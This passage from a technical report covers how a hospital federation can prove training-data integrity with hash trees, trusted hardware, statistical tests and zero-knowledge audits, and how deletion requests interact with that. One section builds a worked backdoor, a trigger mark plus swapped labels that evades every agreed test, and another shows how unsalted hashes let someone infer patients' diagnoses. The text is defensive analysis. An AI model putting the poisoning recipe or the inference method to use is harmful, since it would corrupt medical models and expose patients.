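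Almost all of that time is spent running the classifier. Each share was roughly 130 megabytes, which takes about 0.1 seconds to hash at the speed Guo and colleagues measured. The 2% therefore reflects the running time of one particular filter, and a filter that runs a large image model on every scan could take much longer.

The signed record shows that the filter ran, which is useful only if the filter catches bad records. Guo and colleagues measured the filter's speed but not how much toxic text it missed. B can also run the same program privately to find out which bad records get through.

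Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend attested preprocessing to datasets that do not fit into protected memory. Their system measures each record when the program reads it from disk. Because training programs read records in random order, an ordinary running hash would come out differently every time. The system instead turns each record d, together with its position, into a number and multiplies the numbers:

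h(d₁ ‖ 1) · h(d₂ ‖ 2) · … · h(dₙ ‖ n)

If three records give 5, 7 and 11, their product is 385 in any order. If the program skips the third record, the product is 35, so a verifier who knows the right value can tell that the program did not read everything. The real system does this calculation modulo a very large prime power. dm-verity can't show whether a program read everything, but it stops at the first altered block, while a change shows up in the product only at the end.

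Preprocessing a hundredth of BookCorpus, a large collection of text from novels, took 238 seconds with attestation and 237 without it when the data was in memory. When the program read from disk, it took 379 seconds with attestation and 236 without it. The hardware can also sign a statement that the product and an ordinary hash came from the same data. A consortium could use the same method to link the product to B's registered root.

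### A signature on an inspected dataset

A human inspector can judge things that a filter can't, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. The inspector visits Hospital B, examines the scans and labels, computes the root from those same files, and signs it along with the number of scans and a list of the checks. If B supplied the root, it could show the inspector clean scans and get a signature on the root of different ones.

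The medical authority in Zhang and Muhr's design signs individual records, which makes each record trustworthy but lets B choose which ones to register. A signature on the root also covers which records are included.

Once B has published the root, the inspector can check a random sample of the 10,000 scans instead of reading them all, as with spot checks on training steps. If a sample of 299 scans contains no errors, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. But an attacker can stay below that threshold. If B has relabelled 0.5% of its scans, as in Dahme's attack, a sample of 299 has a 22% chance of including none of them.

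The approach also needs an inspector whom everyone trusts. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) argue in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that such third parties are rarely practical, because they need access to trade secrets, specialised expertise and strong security, and often there is nobody both sides trust. They are writing about companies with proprietary models, and the objection may be weaker for hospitals, which already admit outside inspectors for other purposes.

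Cryptographic papers often assume that the committed data is authentic. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes an authenticated dataset and excludes providers who forge theirs, and Falafel leaves authenticity to a trusted auditor. But authenticating data can involve much less than inspecting it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can guarantee that a weather report came from a certain website but not that the report is correct, though it adds that a trustworthy source is often a good substitute. Similarly, a signature from the scanner would show where an image came from, but the diagnosis attached to it could still be wrong.

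### Proving statistics about hidden data

If nobody outside Hospital B may look at the scans, B can still prove statistics about them. Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues (2023), in *HOLMES*, present a protocol for organisations that train a model together in secure multiparty computation:

1. Each party commits to its data.
2. The parties announce the tests they want.
3. Each party proves that the committed data is the data it entered for training.
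4. Each party proves to every other party, in zero knowledge, that it has calculated its statistics correctly.
5. For tests that combine several datasets, a short joint computation gives the result.

As with spot checks, the parties commit to their data before seeing the tests, so they can't fit the data to the tests. A party that quits after seeing the tests has to use the same data when it tries again.

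A typical test asks whether records fall into categories in the expected proportions. Let N be the number of records, countⱼ the number in category j, and pⱼ the share that category should have. Pearson's chi-squared test computes

Σ (countⱼ − N·pⱼ)² / (N·pⱼ)

and fails if the sum is too large. Suppose 10% of B's 10,000 scans should show tumours. With 1,080 tumours, the sum is 80²/1,000 + 80²/9,000, or about 7.1. The usual limit for two categories is 3.84, so B fails. With 1,050 tumours the sum is about 2.8, and B passes.

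Chang and colleagues tried the protocol on a bank's telephone marketing records. Two parties with 82,376 records between them needed 29.19 seconds for all the tests. One test took 22.3 seconds because it checked whether age, job, marital status and education had the right joint distribution, which involves 37,500 possible combinations.

Holmes keeps 200 running totals instead of a separate count for each combination of values. Separate counts would take far too long, because the computation must hide which combination each record belongs to. For each total, a pseudorandom function assigns +1 or −1 to every combination, and each record adds the number assigned to its combination. The differences between these totals and their expected values give a good estimate of how far the full table of counts is from the expected one. With two to ten parties, the complete set of tests ran 77 to 264 times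 faster than in general-purpose secure computation.

The tests are not very sensitive. When Chang and colleagues altered simulated records one by one, shifting each value by a single unit, the chi-squared tests failed only after about 5% of the records had changed, and tests of the mean only after about 10%. Larger shifts would show up sooner. But these alterations were random, and an attacker can choose changes that cancel out. If B relabels 200 tumours as healthy and 200 healthy scans as tumours, the counts stay the same.

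Stricter limits would cause more false alarms. At the usual limit, honest data fails each test 5% of the time. If four hospitals each take five independent tests, at least one test will fail by chance 64% of the time.

Every test result also leaks one bit of information about the data. A curious partner could find B's average by testing whether it is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until a test succeeds. Chang and colleagues suggest allowing only tests on an agreed list or capping the number of tests. Holmes does not determine which tests an application needs, and Chang and colleagues know of no systematic way to do so.

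### Linking the statistics to training

Holmes can link the tests to training with little overhead because the parties also train in a joint computation. Federated learning needs a separate link, which can add much more overhead than the statistics. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) had two servers compute on shares of the training data, assuming the servers follow the protocol and do not collude. Checking a property such as the proportion of women took 0.01 gigabytes of traffic. Repeating the training on the shares, to show that the model came from this data, took 229 to 1,438 gigabytes and 18 to 35 minutes, even though the networks were small.

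Duddu and colleagues also tried to infer the property from the finished model. The verifier trains many models on data with known proportions, and a classifier learns to infer the proportion from their first-layer weights. This worked well for extreme proportions but not for balanced data. When they set the threshold for 5% false acceptances, the classifier accepted only 53% of the honest models trained on hand X-rays with about half from female patients.

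A consortium that already has attested or proven training doesn't need either method. B can prove its statistics separately, as long as that proof and the training evidence refer to the same root. Akgül and colleagues, whose quotas limit what training draws from a dataset, also attach committed counters to the root, such as counters for a histogram of the labels.

With trusted hardware, the program can calculate the distribution and sign it together with the dataset's hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues did this for the whole of BookCorpus. In memory, the run took 339 minutes with or without the measurements. From disk, it took 577 minutes with them and 332 without, an increase of 74%. They report the overhead as 42.5%, which is the extra time as a share of the longer run.

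### Answering questions after training

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed ZkAudit for questions that come up only when the model is already in use. The trainer publishes a hash of each training record, takes the training order from a public source of randomness, proves every training step, and commits to the final weights.

Later, a user can propose a function F of the data and the weights, such as one that counts the scans of children. The trainer can refuse if F would reveal too much. Otherwise, it publishes the result with a proof that it ran F on the committed data and weights. The table gives the cloud computing cost of some audits.

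| Question | Material | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do any training images resemble a given work? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| Which groups does the training data represent? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| Does a film recommender rank a film unfairly low? | 600 or 14,979 samples | $0.42 or $10.59 |
| How would the recommender differ with other inputs or settings? | Two proven training runs | $8,456 |

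Auditing B's 10,000 scans would cost about $1,060 at the price per photograph, if the scans were no larger than the photographs. The proof of training would cost extra. For image models, the cheapest proof that kept accuracy within 1% of normal training cost $282.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and, as Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge, does not protect against poisoned data. A count of children based on false ages would still have a valid proof.

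*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional requests from people who want to rely on cryptography alone, sampling for large continuous streams, and trusted hardware where everyone accepts it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers proofs too computationally demanding for language models with tens of billions of parameters. Attestable's prover has since made them practical for single answers from models of that size, but not for training.

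An audit can also test how the model behaves. However, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model honestly trained on committed data can pass such an audit and still behave badly on new data, so the test data must be independent of both the model and its training data. A regulator could therefore collect fresh scans after the hospitals have committed to their data and the university has committed to the final model.

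### A backdoor that passes every stated test

Suppose 1,000 of B's 10,000 scans show tumours. B puts a white mark of 32 pixels on 100 of these and labels them healthy. To keep the totals right, it relabels 100 healthy scans as tumours. Each scan has 250,000 pixels, and the consortium has agreed on four tests:

| Stated test | Result for the altered data |
|---|---|
| 10% of the labels are "tumour" | Exactly 10% |
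| The patients' ages match the region's population | Same as before |
| No image is blank or a duplicate | None is |
| The average brightness is normal | Changes by at most 1.3 millionths of the full range |

A model trained on this data may learn to overlook tumours on any scan with the mark. B's cleaning record and proofs would still be genuine. A search for white marks would expose the attack, but the consortium would have to know to look for them. Checking the labels against the images would require a program that recognises tumours reliably, which the hospitals are still trying to build.

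An inspector has a better chance, because a random sample of 299 scans would include at least one of the 200 mislabeled scans 99.8% of the time. But an attacker can instead leave the labels correct and change the images too slightly for a person to notice. The inspector would then sign the root, and the consortium would have to rely on its limits on B's updates.

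## What does a root hash reveal, and what if the data must change?

A dataset commitment has to protect Hospital B's patients as well as the other hospitals, and without salts it can expose the patients. It also has to allow for lawful changes to the data. The root changes whenever a new patient joins, a doctor corrects a diagnosis or someone withdraws consent.

### Guessing a record from its hash

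Suppose B commits to a table in which each row holds a patient's date of birth, sex, postcode area and diagnosis code, and hashes the rows without salts. Anyone who knows the format can hash guesses until one matches, even though nobody can reverse SHA-256. With 36,525 dates of birth in a century, 2 sexes, 1,000 areas and 1,000 diagnoses, there are about 73 billion possible rows. Current graphics cards can compute ten billion hashes a second, so one card can try them all in about seven seconds. A neighbour who knows everything in a patient's row except the diagnosis needs at most 1,000 guesses.

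The guesser also needs a leaf hash to compare with. B doesn't publish its leaf hashes, but inclusion proofs contain some of them. In the eight-record tree, the proof for record 6 includes 30, the leaf hash of record 5. Suppose the auditor has a copy of scan 5 from another study and knows its image code, 28, but not the diagnosis. The label "no tumour" would make the leaf hash 5 + 84 = 89, while "tumour" makes the sum 5 + 84 + 41 = 130, which gives 30, the hash in the proof. The auditor now knows that patient 5 has a tumour, although B never opened that record.

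The hash 34 in the same proof covers records 7 and 8. Someone with both images has four combinations of labels to try. These hash to 34, 11, 21 and 98, so only one matches. Each further record doubles the number of combinations, so a root over 10,000 unknown labels is safe from this kind of search. But someone who already has nearly all the data could still guess the rest. For example, a former employee with last month's copy of the table could use the new root to test guesses about the one patient who has joined since.

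Scans are harder to guess than table rows because nobody can reproduce the noise in an image. But a person with a copy of a scan can still confirm that it is in B's dataset, which may show where the patient went for treatment. An inclusion proof also reveals the record's position. If B sorted its scans by date, the position shows roughly when the patient came in, so B should shuffle the scans before building the tree.

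### One salt for the disk or one for each record

dm-verity uses a single salt for the whole disk. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the salt is an ordinary setup parameter, which the user supplies in plain text next to the root hash. It prevents attackers from preparing one table of hashes and using it against many disks. But it does not slow down anyone who knows it, because they simply put it in front of each guess.

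B could keep this salt secret, but only until it has to open a record. The checker needs the salt to recompute the leaf, and can then test guesses against every other hash in the proof. In a record tree, B should therefore draw a separate random value rᵢ for each record dᵢ:

leafᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ rᵢ ‖ dᵢ)

To open record 6, B reveals the record and r₆. The neighbouring hash still depends on r₅, which is 256 random bits that nobody can guess. For 10,000 scans, the salts take up 320 kilobytes. B could avoid storing them by deriving them all from one secret key, but then it could not destroy one patient's salt alone, which it may need to do later.

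### What VerifiableFL's salted root hides

Guo and colleagues combine the dataset's root with a random salt. If B keeps the salt secret, outsiders cannot use the root to test guesses about the scans. The auditor can still check whether the data has changed by comparing roots, without knowing the salt.

Even with the salt, an observer can see when the dataset changes and can estimate its size from the number of blocks, which B should publish with the root. The signed records also contain a plain hash of each local update as it was before B added noise. Someone who knew the random seed and all of B's data except one label could find that label by repeating the training with each possible value and comparing the hashes. This attack requires exactly reproducible training and extraordinary knowledge, and B can prevent it by keeping the seed secret.

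Equal roots also link projects. If B registers the same disk with the same salt in a university project and a drug company's project, anyone who sees both roots learns that the dataset is the same. Anything one project discloses about its patients, such as that they all have HIV, is then known about the other project's patients too. B can avoid this by using fresh salts for each project. If an auditor needs to know that the datasets match, an attested program can read the data and sign both roots for that auditor alone.

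### Hashes under European data protection law

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has dealt with hashes several times since 2025. In January 2025, it adopted guidelines on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers (EDPB, 2025). According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*, organisations that use one-way functions for this must include a sufficiently random secret value.

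Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), a salted or keyed hash of personal data is still personal data, so the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to it. Unsalted hashes generally don't provide enough confidentiality for a public blockchain. If an organisation keeps the data and the salt off the blockchain and later deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the remaining hash to the person, provided that the hash function is unbroken and the salt never leaked.

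A log of dataset roots that four hospitals copy and cannot rewrite raises the same problems as a blockchain. The EDPB recommends restricting who can take part and using a public blockchain only if public access is necessary. The hospitals can follow this advice by sharing their log only with each other and their auditors. B's commitment is just as binding if B shares its root only with this group.

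The EDPB's advice on what to store is less consistent. It prefers commitments and keyed hashes for data that has to go on a blockchain, but elsewhere it advises against storing hashed personal data there because such data is difficult to correct or erase. It looks more favourably on perfectly hiding commitments, which are useless once the data and the secret value are gone. Pedersen commitments are perfectly hiding. A salted hash tree comes close, but someone with unlimited computing power could in theory search through all the salts.

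It is also unclear whether the university holds personal data if it has only B's root. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, use a test that depends on who has the information. In one example, a hospital gives an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. Whether the institute holds personal data depends on its own means of identifying the patients. By this test, a root with secret salts could be personal data for B and anonymous for the university. But the draft also considers leaks and hacking, and it does not accept a contractual ban on identification as sufficient protection. The consortium would be safest treating roots and leaf hashes as personal data.

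### Giving each change its own version

A corrected diagnosis changes the root just as poisoning does, so the consortium needs a rule for authorised changes, such as giving each root a version number. The log entry for each version contains the old root, the new root, the number of records, the first round in which the new root applies, and signatures from B and from someone who approved the change. The auditor then compares the root in each training record with the root that applied in that round.

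B can also prove how many records it changed. When B relabelled record 6 in the eight-record tree, the leaf hash changed from 76 to 17 and the root hash from 33 to 60. If this is a genuine correction, B sends the auditor both leaf hashes and the siblings 30, 34 and 92. The auditor computes the root from each leaf hash with the same siblings and gets 33 and then 60, so the other seven records must be unchanged.

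The proof would look the same if B had relabelled a tumour to poison the model. The approval must therefore come from someone who can judge the change, such as a radiologist from another institution who has permission to see the scan.

In a tree of 10,000 scans, each correction takes at most 15 hash computations. A dm-verity disk is read-only, so B has to build a new disk image with a new root. Hashing 5 gigabytes takes about 3.4 seconds at the speed Guo and colleagues measured. B can collect corrections and apply them together between two rounds.

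The old version stays in the log. The EDPB accepts that an organisation can sometimes correct a blockchain entry by adding a later one that cancels it, but in other cases the person's right to correction requires erasure.

### Showing that records were only added

Adding new patients is easier because B can prove that it did not change any existing records. Laurie and colleagues define a consistency proof, which shows that the first m records are the same in an old tree and a larger new one.

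Suppose B adds two patients to its eight records. Record 9 has image code 21 and no tumour, so its leaf is 72. Record 10 has image code 50 and a tumour, so its leaf is 01. Their parent is 24, from 3 × 72 + 7 × 1 + 1 = 224. Under the splitting rule, the first eight records form the left half of the new tree. The new root is 68, from 3 × 33 + 7 × 24 + 1 = 268. B sends the auditor only the hash 24. The auditor combines it with the old root, 33, and gets the new root, 68, so the old tree is intact inside the new one.

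The proof is longer if the old number of records is not a power of two. In an example by Laurie and colleagues, the proof for growing from three records to seven contains four hashes. The maximum number of hashes is log₂ n, rounded up, plus one, where n is the number of records in the new tree. If B grows from 10,000 scans to 10,200, the proof needs at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

A dataset with corrections or deletions fails this check because its first m records have changed. The consortium can solve this with a second tree whose leaves are the log's version entries. B may change its record tree, but the log only grows, and a consistency proof shows that nobody has removed or rewritten an old version.

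In Laurie and colleagues' system, the log also returns a signed timestamp for each entry it accepts. If the log operator cannot later provide an inclusion proof for that entry, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. A dishonest operator could still show different histories to different readers, so the hospitals should compare the latest root each has received from the log.

### One deletion between rounds

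Suppose patient 5 withdraws consent after the third round. B then does the following:

1. It deletes the scan, the label and the salt r₅, including all backup copies.
2. It replaces leaf 5 with a fixed marker for deleted records and recomputes the three hashes above it.
3. It sends the auditor the old leaf hash, 30, and the siblings 76, 34 and 92.
4. It enters the new version in the log before the fourth round, with the signature of a data protection officer who has seen the patient's request.

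In the toy tree, the marker is 00. A real marker would need its own prefix, such as 0x02, so that no record could have the same hash.

```
                            33→43
            92                              08→38
    58              31              23→33           34
37      78      02      32      30→00   76      40      59
```

The log now has two versions:

| Version | Root | Rounds | Records | Reason |
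|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 1–3 | 8 | Registration |
| 2 | 43 | From 4 | 7 | One deletion |

The auditor computes the root 33 with the old leaf and 43 with the marker, which confirms that B removed record 5 and changed nothing else. If B's training record for round 4 still contains the root 33, B has trained on the withdrawn scan. The log omits the deleted position because that could itself be information about the patient.

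B has to keep the old leaf hash, 30, to prove that record 6 was in version 1. This is acceptable only if B used a separate salt for each record. Without the salt r₅, the hash no longer reveals anything and serves only to verify other records. The EDPB describes a similar state for blockchain entries that have lost their meaning but still support integrity checks. In an unsalted tree, the auditor could still use that hash to work out the patient's diagnosis.

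A dm-verity disk is less suitable for this because all its blocks share one salt. If B destroys the salt to protect patient 5, it can no longer open version 1 of the disk for anyone. B would also have to keep a record tree if auditors might later ask about the other patients.

Deletion also destroys evidence, because the auditor can no longer replay the steps in rounds 1 to 3 that used record 5. B could exploit this by claiming that 100 patients with poisoned scans had withdrawn their consent, which is another reason why the data protection officer must see the requests. The auditor should therefore check each round soon after it ends. If another institution stores encrypted backups of B's scans, each scan needs its own key, so that the consortium can destroy one key without losing the other scans.

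B cannot refuse the deletion on the grounds that it would complicate audits. If consent is the legal basis for storing the data, the EDPB requires B to delete or anonymise the data after the patient withdraws consent, and does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse.

### Proving that a record is absent

The marker shows that position 5 is empty, but patient 5 might also appear elsewhere in the dataset. To prove that a patient is absent, B can sort the records by patient number. Suppose the numbers are 103, 118, 127 and 140, and B deletes patient 118's record. B then opens the records of patients 103 and 127 and shows that they are next to each other. If patient 118 were still in the sorted list, that record would be between them.

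Showing that patients 103 and 127 are neighbours in the list proves that 118 is absent only if the list is sorted. In the list 103, 127, 118, 140, they are neighbours but 118 is present. An attested program or a zero-knowledge proof therefore has to check the order of every new version. The proof of absence also discloses two other patients' numbers. To avoid this, B can sort by a keyed hash of the number, but then has to prove that it computed the hash for patient 118 correctly.

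Another option is a tree with a leaf for every possible patient number and a marker in each unused leaf. Six-digit numbers require a million leaves. Patient 118 can only be in one place, so an inclusion proof of at most 20 hashes for the marker there is enough to show that the patient is absent, and nobody has to check the order of the leaves.

Either method shows only that the dataset has no record under that number. B could still have filed the same scan under another one.

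### The record's effect on the model

Removing a record from the tree does not undo the training that used it. In the toy model with one weight w, suppose B has two records with x = 1, one with y = 2 and one with y = 10. Training starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient step per round, using a step size of 0.5 and the gradient averaged over B's records. After the first round, the patient with y = 10 withdraws.

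| | Weight after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record deleted after round 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Record never included | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

B used the correct version of the dataset in every round, yet the deleted record still affects the weight. In this model the difference halves each round, but larger models may retain such effects for much longer. The A3FL backdoor, for example, long outlasted the attack, although it was designed to. In a federation, the other hospitals also train the shared model, so their later updates depend on the deleted record too.

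The model itself may therefore contain personal data. The EDPB points out that attackers can extract training data from supposedly anonymous models or infer that a certain person was in the dataset. It suggests comparing two versions of the model, one trained with the person's record and one without it. If someone can draw a conclusion about the person only from the version with the record, that conclusion relies on the person's data.

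The surest remedy is to return to the last shared model from before the record was used in training and repeat every later round without the record. For patient 5, that means restarting training from the beginning, with all four hospitals taking part. The auditor can then trace the new model back through the signed records and check that B can prove the patient is absent from every root it used. Rizzini and colleagues say that one of the main uses of verifiable federated learning is proving that a model was trained without certain data, such as records with revoked consent. They also say that keeping commitments auditable while respecting the right to be forgotten is one of the field's challenges.

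Machine unlearning methods are meant to avoid this work by adjusting the finished model. But different datasets can in theory lead to the same weights, so *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* argued that an auditor has to verify the procedure instead of the weights. B could run an agreed unlearning program in an exclave, which would sign a record of the old model, the dataset root 43 and the new model. That record would prove the program ran, but the amount of patient 5's influence removed would depend on the unlearning method.
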